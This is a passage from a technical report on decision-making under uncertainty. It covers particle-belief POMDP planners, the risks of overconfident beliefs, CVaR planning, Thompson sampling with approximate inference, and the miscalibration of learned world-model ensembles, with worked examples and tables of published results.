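The scores are average rewards, with standard errors of at most 1.3. In Light Dark and Sub Hunt, the two planners that should collapse according to the theory scored about the same as QMDP, as predicted. In Light Dark, they headed straight for the origin and never learned their position well enough to declare it. Weighted particles helped greatly in the three problems where the agent must give up some reward to gain information. In Multilane, where it gains information without giving up reward, DESPOT won because a deeper and better tree mattered more than rich beliefs.

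Rounding observations into bins also makes them coincide. It gave the best score in Light Dark, which has one reading per step, but only with some bin sizes. In Sub Hunt, each observation has eight sonar readings, so ten bins per reading would make 100 million combinations. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no bin size that worked there.

### What a guarantee requires

The benchmarks do not show that weighted particles lead to the best plan, but *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2019) proves this for one simplified search, which expands every node and is too slow for anything but toy problems. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to a class of planners by treating each set of C weighted particles as a state in an ordinary decision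 process. With enough particles, the action values in this process come arbitrarily close to those of the original problem. Any planner that solves this process well therefore also finds good action values for the original problem, though each simulated step takes about C times as much computation.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- the agent has finitely many actions, and the problem ends after at most D steps;
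- rewards are bounded, and the discount factor γ is below 1;
- the planner can run a simulator and evaluate the density of any observation;
- no sequence of observations is more than ρ times as probable under one sequence of states as it is on average over all the sequences the planner might simulate.

A sufficient number of particles is then

C = max{ (4Vρ/λ)², (64V²/λ²) [D log(24 |A|^((D+1)/D) V²D/λ²) + log(1/δ)] }.

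Here |A| is the number of actions and V is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. With this many particles, the search in the proof has errors larger than λ/(1 − γ) with probability at most δ. The formula does not include the size of the state space, so the planner can handle a huge one if ρ is moderate.

Informative observations make the ratio ρ large, and with it the requirement. The planner simulates states before it knows the reading, and few of them fit a precise reading, which is also why precise readings make a particle filter's weights collapse. For the robot's crates, with prior variance P and noise variance R, a reading at the centre of the prior gives a ratio of √(1 + P/R) per crate, and the ratios for separate crates multiply. With P = R, ten crates give a ratio of 32. A camera whose noise has a tenth of that standard deviation gives about 10¹⁰, and the first term of the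 formula grows with the square of the ratio. Strictly, Gaussian noise violates the assumption that the ratio is bounded, because an extreme enough reading can make it arbitrarily large. Limiting the readings to a finite range makes the ratio bounded.

Even when the ratio is small, the formula is not a practical guide to how many particles to use. In the two-door problem, ρ is at most 2 because there are only two equally likely arrangements. Suppose the action values must be accurate to within 0.1, about half the gap between listening and waiting, over ten steps and with 95 percent confidence. The formula then gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ particles, whereas PFT-DPW did well on the benchmarks with 20 particles. Lim and colleagues also report that a modest number is often adequate in practice.

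A further theorem shows that an agent that repeatedly plans this way will collect nearly the best possible reward, provided an exact Bayesian update supplies the belief at the start of every search. The guarantee therefore covers the beliefs inside the tree but not the one at its root. If the agent's filter has made the root belief too narrow, a near-optimal search will find a plan that is nearly optimal for that incorrect belief.

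### Does deep reinforcement learning make the same assumption?

Many agents learn how to act from simulated or real experience instead of searching a tree. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs*, argue that the QMDP assumption underlies many popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They cite seven works from 2019 to 2023, including SLAC, DualSMC and Dreamer, which learns from imagined futures. In SLAC and DualSMC, the critic, a network that estimates future reward, takes as input a single state drawn from the belief, so it learns the value of that state but cannot learn the value of resolving the uncertainty. The list does not show how common the assumption is in current systems.

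Abdulsamad and colleagues compared SLAC and DualSMC with their own method, P3O, and DVRL, whose critic takes the whole set of particles as input. All four used the same 32-particle filter with the correct observation model. The QMDP assumption did not visibly hurt performance on two tasks with hidden velocities, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. On a two-dimensional version of Light Dark, SLAC and DualSMC did poorly, while P3O and DVRL learned to visit the light first. Only P3O and DVRL solved a task in which the agent senses directions but not distances and must weave from side to side to work out how far it has to go.

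The Light Dark result probably overstates how much the assumption affects planning itself. Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that agents that never visit the light also train on much noisier observations, which slows their learning. They expect QMDP-based methods to scale better on problems where actions do not affect what the agent can find out.

### Looking further ahead before assuming full knowledge

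*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, an October 2026 analysis, proposes a compromise. Its planner starts from a particle belief, searches over beliefs for d steps, and only then applies the QMDP value. The regret bound, which limits the total reward the agent loses, has a separate term for each of the four errors listed earlier. More particles and simulations reduce their own terms but leave the QMDP bias unchanged. Only a deeper search reduces the bias, which is at most

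γ^(d+1) Ξ / (1 − γ).

Here Ξ is the most an agent could gain, under any belief, by seeing the state just before choosing its action, if the state were visible afterwards either way. In the two-door problem, Ξ is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, so the bound is 9.5 × 0.95^d. The bound shrinks slowly as d grows because waiting loses so little value. If listening gives only a direction that is correct 85 percent of the time, an exact search over beliefs with QMDP values at the end must go 18 steps deep before it ranks listening above waiting.

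Searching fewer steps ahead is enough when later rewards are discounted more heavily. In one test, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 could either earn 1 per step by matching a hidden context that rarely changed, or give up a step's reward to sense the context. The table shows the discounted average reward per step for exact searches of different depths.

| Accuracy of sensing | d = 0 or 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | Best possible |
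|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| 85% | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.798 |

An agent searching to depth 0 or 1 never used its sensor, however accurate the sensor was. A weak sensor is worth using only if the agent can take several readings, so even a depth of 3 was too shallow when the sensor was 65 percent accurate.

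Sampled searches have another problem, because a deeper tree spreads the same simulations over more nodes. Leaving aside which sensing accuracy the planner comparison used, the best policy on this task scored 7.45 in total reward and QMDP scored 5.54. A depth-2 search with 6,144 simulator calls per decision scored 7.30, while a depth-3 search with 2,304 calls scored only 5.69. POMCP scored about 5.5 and barely improved with four times as many calls. Single-particle nodes cannot explain this, because the observations were discrete.

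With continuous observations, the planner must sort readings into bins, and the size of the tree grows exponentially with its depth and the number of readings per step. For this reason, d is 0 in the analysis's own deep reinforcement learning experiments, which include simulated walking robots with hidden positions or velocities. Those agents track their uncertainty with particles but choose actions under the QMDP assumption.

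## How does a belief that is too narrow lead to risky actions?

A planner uses its belief to judge how much safety margin to leave, what might go wrong, which action is best, and whether to learn more before committing. A belief that is too narrow can distort each of these judgments, though in one important class of control problems the belief's width has no effect on the action.

### Safety margins

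Suppose the robot accepts a 1 percent chance of hitting the crate each time it passes. If its error is Gaussian, it should keep 2.33 standard deviations between its path and the crate's estimated edge, because the error exceeds that distance in one direction 1 percent of the time. The five-member ensemble filter described earlier computes a variance of 0.445, but its mean squared error is 0.63. Its computed standard deviation is 6.7 centimetres, while its typical error is 7.9 centimetres. The robot therefore leaves 15.5 centimetres, which is only 1.96 times its typical error, so it hits the crate on about 2.5 percent of passes.

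With a stricter target, the actual risk exceeds the target by a larger factor. If the robot aims for a risk of 0.01 percent, its actual risk is about 0.09 percent, nearly nine times the target. It would hit a crate once in about 1,100 passes instead of once in 10,000. For a target of one in a million, the actual risk is 32 times the target. The tail of a Gaussian falls off faster and faster with distance, so the same proportional error in the width multiplies the risk by more when the margin is larger.

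| Belief | Stated variance | Actual mean squared error | Actual risk, 1% target | Actual risk, 0.01% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crate, 20 members | 0.487 | 0.527 | 1.3% | 0.018% |
| One crate, 5 members | 0.445 | 0.63 | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| Hidden crate among 50 others, 20 members | 0.34 | 1.5 | 13% | 4% |

These calculated figures assume that the error is Gaussian with one fixed variance and that every ensemble has the average variance. In practice, the variance differs a great deal between five-member ensembles. Averaging the risk over the ensembles that a square-root filter might draw raises the risks in the second row to about 4 percent and 1 percent, and the 1 percent risk is about 100 times the stricter target. The narrowest eighth of the ensembles accounts for more than four fifths of that 1 percent.

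A belief that is too narrow doesn't always lead to riskier actions. Other errors can offset it: many planners take conservative shortcuts when they calculate collision risk, and these may more than make up for the narrow belief. In a corridor with two metres to spare, the belief's width makes no practical difference. And if the crate's estimated position blocks the path, a narrower belief raises the calculated chance of a hit, so the robot is less likely to take that path.

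### Hazards that no particle represents

A sampled belief can also leave out a danger altogether. If a hazard has probability p and the agent draws N independent particles, all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If a hazard has a probability of 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 particles will include it. With 20 particles, that chance is 82 percent. The agent needs 299 particles to have a 95 percent chance of including the hazard at least once, and about ten times as many if the hazard is ten times rarer.

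Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a metal bar sticks out of the crate, and that hitting it carries a penalty of 1,000. Passing close then has an expected penalty of 10. Passing wide always has a penalty of 5, so it is the better choice. With 100 particles, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the bar. The robot then estimates a penalty of 0 for passing close and takes that route. In the remaining cases, at least one particle contains the bar, and the robot passes wide.

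The estimated risk is still correct on average, because the occasional ensemble with the bar in three or four particles makes up for those with the bar in none. So sampling can also make the robot too careful. If passing wide had a cost of 15, the close pass would be the better choice, but the robot would reject it whenever two or more of its 100 particles contained the bar, which happens 26 percent of the time.

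Missing a rare good state can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a side door is unlocked 1 percent of the time, trying it reduces the robot's reward by 5, and getting through increases it by 1,000. The robot should always try the door, but in 37 percent of cases no particle represents the door as unlocked, and the robot walks past. A small sample usually misses rare states, which makes the agent too rash if those states are bad and too cautious if they are good.

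Particle filters miss the bar more often than the formula suggests, because resampling copies particles, so they are no longer independent. If 100 particles descend from only 20 distinct states, the chance of missing the bar is closer to 82 percent. Resampling can also delete a hazard the filter had included. When one of 100 equally weighted particles contains the bar, one round of resampling has a 37 percent chance of dropping it. After ten rounds, the bar is gone in about 84 percent of cases, even if no reading gave evidence against it.

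*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) notes that losing track of a hypothesis can have serious consequences in some parts of the state space and almost none in others. Their filter uses a model of these consequences when it generates particles, so it is more likely to keep the critical states. They tried it in two mobile-robot domains. Monte Carlo tree search has the same difficulty and can struggle badly with rare events that carry large penalties, according to *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017). In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) found that the planner DESPOT performed better on problems with rare but critical events when it used importance sampling, which draws some events more often than they occur and reduces their weight to compensate. These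 results come from running planners, but they show only indirectly that hazards were missing, through the improvement when the hazards were restored.

For some methods, the number of samples needed can be calculated. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) uses a particle belief and conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to keep a robot safe. If the true value and k samples are independent draws from one distribution, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it exceeds all k with probability 1/(k + 1). To guarantee a risk of at most δ, the robot therefore needs at least (1 − δ)/δ samples, which is 99 for a risk of 1 percent and 9,999 for 0.01 percent. With 20 samples, the lowest risk it can guarantee is 4.8 percent. The guarantee is proven, but it assumes that the samples and the true value come from the same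 distribution. Samples from a belief that is too narrow violate this assumption, however many the robot draws.

### Choosing the action that looks best

A planner overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others, so if it takes the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's example, three actions are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With ten actions the highest would average 1.54, and with a hundred, 2.51.

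The effect follows from an inequality that holds for any random variables X₁, X₂ and so on:

E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ].

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows how this can reverse a decision. An agent can stop with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, each with a reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the agent had tried ten of these actions once each, the best would look worth about 1.44 on average, so the agent would choose to move.

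The curse is weaker when the actions' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three actions with evenly spaced true values and measured how far the chosen action's true value fell short of its estimate. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original article's figures, which were too low. The gaps and shortfalls below are in units of the estimates' standard deviation.

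| Gap between true values | Average shortfall, as first published | Average shortfall, corrected | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse makes the agent too optimistic but does not favour dangerous actions. It does favour them when their estimates are noisier, as they usually are if the danger is a rare, large loss. Suppose a robot can pass wide at a known cost of 5, or choose among ten close paths, each with its own 1 percent chance of a collision that costs 1,000. It tests every path with 100 separate simulations. Any one path shows no collision with probability 0.37, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 99 percent. The robot will therefore almost always choose a close path whose estimated cost is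 zero but whose true expected cost is 10.

Testing all the paths on the same particles helps if one hazard threatens them all, since the chance of missing it then stays at 37 percent. But a flexible plan can still fit the sample too closely. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) evaluates plans on a fixed set of sampled scenarios, and a plan with enough branches could avoid the crate only at the positions in those scenarios. To prevent this, it subtracts a penalty for the plan's size from its estimated value. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions fitted to data and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. A planner can also exploit the errors of a learned model in this way.

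The optimizer's curse comes from noise in the estimates, and it occurs even if the belief has the right width. Overconfidence matters because it weakens Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, in which the agent moves each estimate towards a prior mean before comparing them. If the true values of the actions have variance τ² and the estimates have error variance σ², the agent should keep only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's distance from the prior mean. With the correct variances, the expected disappointment is zero.

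Suppose τ² and σ² are both 1 and there are three actions. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, but the action with that estimate is worth only 0.60 on average. Multiplying the estimate by the correct fraction, one half, removes the gap. An agent that believes its error variance is only 0.5 multiplies by two thirds instead, so it expects 0.80 and overestimates the action's value by 0.20 on average. It still picks the same action from the three, because shrinking all the estimates by the same fraction does not change their order. But it would wrongly prefer that action to a safe alternative known to be worth 0.70.

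### Planning for the worst cases

An obvious response to these dangers is to give bad outcomes more weight. Engineers often use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random cost X it is

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }.

When α is 1, this is the ordinary expected cost. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. With 20 equally weighted particles and α = 0.1, the agent averages the costs of only the two worst particles, so the estimate depends heavily on how well those two represent the tail.

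Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 and the correct belief gives it a probability of 5 percent, so the expected cost is 5. At α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are collisions, so the CVaR is 50. If a narrow belief gives a collision a probability of only 2 percent, the expected cost falls by 3, to 2, while the CVaR falls by 30, to 20.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, prove a general version. Their planner replaces the expected cost of each step with its CVaR under the current belief, then adds up the steps as usual. For any fixed policy, the gap between its value under exact beliefs and its value under particle beliefs is at most

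(Δ/α) Σ γᵏ εₖ.

Here Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible cost, and γ is the discount factor. The error εₖ is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the probabilities under the exact and particle beliefs that the cost k steps ahead is below the threshold. In the collision example, ε is 0.03, so the bound for a single step is 100 × 0.03/0.1 = 30, which equals the error found above.

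So a more cautious agent needs a more accurate belief for the bound to apply, because every εₖ must be smaller than α. The number of particles sufficient for this grows roughly as 1/α², so moving from the worst tenth of outcomes to the worst hundredth would take about 100 times as many. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error can be smaller. At α = 0.01, both beliefs in the example give a CVaR of 100, because each gives a collision a probability of more than 1 percent. The mistake would not affect an agent that cautious, but a belief that left out the collision altogether would badly mislead it.

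The factor 1/α appears in the bound once. Iterated CVaR, an older approach, applies CVaR to the planner's future beliefs at every step, and its bound grows as 1/α raised to the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion.

Pariente and Indelman tested the method by changing the cost calculation in POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, the two weighted-particle planners from the previous section. They ran four simulated tasks for 500 episodes each, with 200 particles and α = 0.1. In the first task, a robot crosses an area with obstacles that impose a penalty of 400 one time in ten. The other tasks are pushing an object past an obstacle, chasing a target near danger areas, and avoiding ghosts in a version of Pac-Man. The results for POMCPOW were as follows.

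| Task | Dangerous encounters per episode, expected cost | Dangerous encounters per episode, CVaR cost | Episodes reaching the goal, expected cost | Episodes reaching the goal, CVaR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle crossing | 2.28 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing | 2.79 | 1.66 | 64% | 33% |
| Chase | 4.03 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.57 | – | – |

The cautious planner met danger less often in every task, but it often gave up when the object had to pass close to the obstacle. Some of these gains have little to do with beliefs. In the chase, entering a danger area gave a reward of +10 nine times out of ten and −90 otherwise. The average was zero, so a planner that maximized average reward had no reason to stay out. In the obstacle crossing, the cautious planner also earned a better average reward, −23 against −104. A planner that maximized average reward could not have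 scored lower, so the ordinary POMCPOW must have searched poorly or had unsuitable settings. Pariente and Indelman had tuned all the planners to minimize the CVaR cost.

The experiments do not test whether a bad belief harms a cautious planner more. Pariente and Indelman varied the number of particles from 50 to 500 with PFT-DPW on two of the tasks, and the cautious version kept its advantage throughout. Despite its enormous bound, iterated CVaR did slightly better than the new method on two of the four tasks when combined with POMCPOW. The theorem therefore shows only that amplification by 1/α can happen, and these planners worked well with far fewer particles than the theory requires.

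### Learning which action is best

So far the agent's mistakes have not affected what it learns, but an agent that is too sure of itself may stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it takes. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows linearly, the agent keeps losing the same amount per step on average, whereas with slower growth the average loss per step goes to zero.

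Thompson sampling is a popular method for such problems. At each step the agent draws one set of average rewards from its belief and takes the action that would be best if that draw were true. A wide belief makes it try many actions, and it settles on one as the belief narrows. With exact beliefs, its regret grows sublinearly under standard conditions.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the belief can make the regret linear, even if the error stays equally small at every step. They measure the error with a family of divergences between the exact belief p and the approximate belief q:

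D_a = [1 − ∫ p(x)^a q(x)^(1−a) dx] / [a(1 − a)].

The order a (unrelated to the α in CVaR) determines which mistakes count most. Low orders give little penalty to an approximation that omits part of the exact belief, and high orders give little penalty to one that spreads too far. The limits at a = 0 and a = 1 are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

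The proof for beliefs that are too narrow works for every order below 1. It uses two actions, the first better than the second, and approximates the exact belief by deleting every possibility in which the first action is better and rescaling the rest. An agent that samples from this approximation always takes the second action. If the second action's rewards carry no information about the difference between the two actions, the exact belief about which is better never changes, so the error doesn't change either.

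The error can be tiny if the agent starts out nearly certain of the wrong answer. When the exact belief gives the second action a 99 percent chance of being better, the divergence of order 0 is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and stays there. With an even prior, the error is 0.69 in the same construction. The theorem therefore describes a worst case, in which the prior is misleading and the approximation removes the 1 percent of probability that the prior gave to the truth.

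Beliefs that are too wide can also fail. For every order above 0, the construction moves some probability from the better action to the worse one at each step. With an error of at most 0.01 at order 1, it can make the agent take the worse action about 1 percent of the time, no matter how much evidence the agent has collected.

A little forced exploration fixes the first failure but not the second. At step t, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, such as 1/t, which adds up to about seven random actions in the first thousand steps. Phan and colleagues prove that this makes the regret sublinear for orders of 0 and below, even if the error is large. The random actions make the exact belief concentrate on the truth, and an approximation with a bounded error must then do the same. For example, if the exact belief gives the worse of two actions a probability of one in ten billion,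 and the error at order 0 is at most 1, the approximation can give that action a probability of at most about 5 percent. This limit keeps falling as the evidence grows.

The theorem assumes that the approximation stays within a fixed distance of the exact belief at every step. A filter whose errors build up over time may not satisfy this condition. A small ensemble can satisfy it, because only the probability of choosing each action matters for this theorem. An ensemble whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps satisfies the condition with high probability.

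Phan and colleagues also varied the width of the belief in simulations of a two-action problem with a misleading prior. One agent sampled from the exact belief, a narrow agent from a version with the standard deviations multiplied by 0.3, and a wide agent from a version with them multiplied by 4.5. Averaged across 1,000 runs of 100 steps, the narrow and wide agents both had more regret than the exact one. The narrow agent mostly stayed with the worse action. Forced exploration reduced the narrow agent's regret but did not help the wide agent. Forced exploration also helped a two-member ensemble on the same problem and a five-member ensemble on a problem with 50 actions.

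In a further test, the narrow agent chose from a belief built on the exact agent's experience, and its regret fell substantially. Its choices had been poor mainly because it had collected too little evidence about the better action. Of the evidence in this section, this comes closest to measuring what a narrow belief does to a running agent, although it is a simulation and the harm is lost reward, not accidents.

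Limiting the error in both directions gives a stronger result. In *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) bound two divergences, one with an order above 1 and one with an order below 0. Together, these bounds limit how much the approximation can omit or add. For actions with yes-or-no rewards, they prove that regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, which is the best possible rate, however large the fixed bound on the error.

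The result applies to an agent that computes a high quantile of its belief about each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest quantile, instead of using Thompson sampling. The two bounds limit how far an approximate quantile can be from the exact one. Huang and colleagues show that bounding only one divergence is not enough for this method either. Their theorem requires a smooth belief that gives some probability to every possible average reward, so it does not cover a raw set of 20 particles, which gives zero probability to every value between the particles.

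### When the width of the belief does not matter

Overconfidence has no direct effect on the action in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a classic problem in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and costs grow with the squares of the effort and the deviation from a target. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the state is visible, the best action is a fixed matrix times the state, and the lowest achievable future cost is quadratic in the state. If the state is hidden, then by a standard theorem the best action is the same matrix times the mean of the belief.

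One step shows why. Suppose the robot is supposed to keep a set distance from the wall. Its deviation is x, it corrects by a, and the cost is (x + a)² + ra², where r is the price of effort. If the belief has mean m and variance V, the expected cost is

(m + a)² + V + ra².

The variance V is a separate term that the action cannot change, so the best correction is −m/(1 + r) for any V. With r = 1 and an estimated deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot moves back 5 centimetres whether its stated variance is 0.445 or 0.63. In the linear Gaussian model, actions do not affect future variances either, so the agent has no reason to seek information and loses nothing by undervaluing it.

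Overconfidence can still do harm indirectly. A robot that understates V expects a lower cost than it will incur. It also gives too little weight to the next reading, which makes the next mean less accurate. In this problem, an error e in the mean adds e²/(1 + r) to the cost. The five-member filter's mean squared error is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for exact inference, so its estimation errors add 26 percent more to the cost. Correcting the filter's stated variance after the update would still not change its current action.

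The exception depends on equal penalties for errors in either direction. Suppose instead that the penalty is 1 for every centimetre of unnecessary clearance from the crate and c for every centimetre by which the robot's path overlaps it. The best path then leaves a gap that is large enough with probability c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the best path runs along the estimated edge itself, and the width of the belief again has no effect. If c is 99, the best gap is 2.33 standard deviations, the same margin needed for a 1 percent risk of collision.

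## Do learned world models understate their own errors?

So far, the agent has had a given model of the world and has been uncertain only about the state. Many agents learn their model from recorded experience, and a learned model can be wrong. Engineers usually estimate uncertainty about the model by training several neural networks and measuring how much they disagree. In a learned model of a walking robot, the disagreement was far smaller than the actual error, although it was largest where the errors were largest. Much of the other recent evidence shows only that plans achieve less reward than the model predicted, which can also happen for other reasons.

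### How an agent learns a model and represents its doubt

Researchers call such a learned model a world model. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it as a system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the current state and action. To build one, the robot records what it did and what happened next, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its predictions match the records. The robot then plans with rollouts, feeding each predicted state back into the network as the next input.

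*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, and a single network can output a variance for it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. To estimate it, engineers train M networks f₁, …, f_M on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, gives the usual formulas for the prediction and the disagreement:

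μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The members of the ensemble are now networks, but their predictions form an ensemble in the earlier sense, with a mean and a spread.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this use of neural networks in 2017, and Chua and colleagues applied it to planning in 2018 with "probabilistic ensembles". Each network outputs a mean and a variance and starts training from different random parameters. In a common version, each step of a rollout uses a randomly chosen network, so the simulated futures reflect both kinds of uncertainty.

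### Why several networks can agree and be wrong

Suppose the robot learns its stopping distance from recordings made on dry floors. On a wet floor, five networks might all predict about 20 centimetres when the true distance is 60. They agree because they learned from the same data and extrapolate from it in similar ways.

We can write the error of network m as b + e_m, where b is the error that all the networks share and e_m is its own error, with variance σ². The disagreement between networks measures only σ², but the mean squared error of their average prediction is b² + σ²/M. Adding networks shrinks the second term but leaves the shared error. If b is 3 and σ is 1, five networks have a spread of about 1 and a typical error of about 3, and the spread-error ratio is 0.36. With 500 networks, the ratio would be 0.33.

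Drawing more rollouts from one network helps even less, because it only estimates that network's predictions more precisely. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that generates a video of what each action would do. In the recordings for one task, pushing blocks on a table, the robot usually took a default action. Regret was 0 for the best available action and 1 for a random one. When 5 percent of the recordings showed other actions, averaging 16 rollouts instead of one lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When only 0.5 percent did, regret stayed above 0.68.

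### Direct measurements on a walking robot

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published world model of a four-legged robot. The model has five networks that predict joint movements and other body measurements 50 times a second, and Singh compared the spread of their predictions with their actual errors. If the spread were an accurate measure of uncertainty and the errors were Gaussian, 68 percent of errors would lie within one standard deviation. Over the first 100 steps, or two seconds, only 4.6 percent did. Nobody recorded which data trained the published model, so the test may have included its training data. In Singh's own models, testing on training data made the spread look more accurate over the same number of steps.

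The networks understated their errors for three reasons. The spread of their predictions was already too small one step ahead, before errors could build up. The networks also had 89 percent of their parameters in common. Finally, the published code feeds the average prediction back to all five networks after every step, which discards their disagreement. Letting each network continue from its own prediction raised the share of errors within one standard deviation from 4.6 to 33 percent.

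Singh also trained new ensembles, some with shared parameters and some with fully separate networks. The table shows the one-step results, converted to the spread-error ratio used earlier.

| Ensemble of five networks | Spread-error ratio, one step ahead | Errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps, each network run separately |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 0.08 | 33% |
| Retrained, shared parameters | 0.36 | 46% |
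| Retrained, separate networks | 0.62 | 60% |
| Correct Gaussian uncertainty | 1 | 68% |

The two retrained rows use only four stretches of recording. In a larger test with 20 stretches, the shares were 42 percent for shared parameters and 48 percent for three separate networks. Separate networks therefore did better, but their predictions were still too narrow. In the five-network comparison, the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

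The published model had a further fault, in the variance that each network outputs for randomness in the world. Its training code draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalizes the squared distance from the true value y. The expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is 0, however noisy the world is. On artificial data with known noise, this rule gave a σ 22 times too small, while training on the Gaussian likelihood gave almost the correct value. This is a mistake in the training objective, not an effect of using few samples. The planner does not use this variance, so the mistake did not affect the disagreement results above.

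The disagreement still indicated where the model was wrong. Its rank correlation with the error over 100 steps was 0.90, and it ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did. Singh tested one robot with one gait. The study measures overconfidence directly, but because Singh did not train a controller, it does not show how much overconfidence would harm the robot's behaviour.

### Disagreement can shrink while the error grows

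Many world models for robots with cameras predict a latent state, a compact code for each image, instead of the image itself. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the latent model used by Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined futures. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated movement tasks and added five networks to measure disagreement. They started 50-step rollouts from the most and least familiar states and ran the same actions in the simulator.

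The networks' disagreement was high at first in the unfamiliar states but soon fell to the level seen in familiar ones, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues explain this as an attractor effect, in which imagined futures drift back towards situations common in the training data. In the stopping example, an imagined slide on a wet floor might turn into an ordinary stop on a dry one, after which the networks agree again. The evidence for the attractor is mainly visual, and they treat it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The evidence for a gap between disagreement and error is clearer, but the two are measured in different units, so the experiment does not give a spread-error ratio.

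The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Data collected from well-trained agents tends to show successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts towards situations familiar from that data also drifts towards good ones.

Away from the training data, disagreement may not even rank errors correctly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when actions came from the policy for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. This matters because a planner compares actions that the robot may rarely have taken. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) makes the similar point that a model's stated uncertainty can be calibrated for the policy that collected the data but not for the policy that uses the model.

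### Why variational training gives narrow beliefs

Latent models may also become overconfident when they infer the latent state from observations. They usually do this by variational inference, which replaces the exact belief p with the closest member q of a simpler family. Dreamer's original model uses Gaussians with no correlations between variables. Its training measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log q − log p over states drawn from q. This is the order-0 divergence from the results on Thompson sampling, so it penalizes q only slightly for leaving out part of p.

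Suppose the robot measures its distance to a crate well but is unsure where both are along the corridor. In units of 10 centimetres, its exact belief gives each position a variance of 1, with a correlation ρ between them. If q has variances v₁ and v₂ and no correlation, the divergence is, apart from a constant,

½ [ (v₁ + v₂)/(1 − ρ²) − log v₁ − log v₂ ].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v₁ = v₂ = 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9, each variance is 0.19. The resulting standard deviation is 4.4 centimetres when it should be 10, and either position would fall outside its "95 percent" margin 39 percent of the time.

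Minimizing KL(p‖q) instead of KL(q‖p) gives the correct variance for each position. But the robot's plan may depend more on the gap between the robot and the crate. The variance of that gap is 2 − 2ρ in the exact belief and v₁ + v₂ in the approximate one.

| Belief, with ρ = 0.9 | Variance of each position | Variance of the gap | Determinant of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
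| Minimizing KL(q‖p) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
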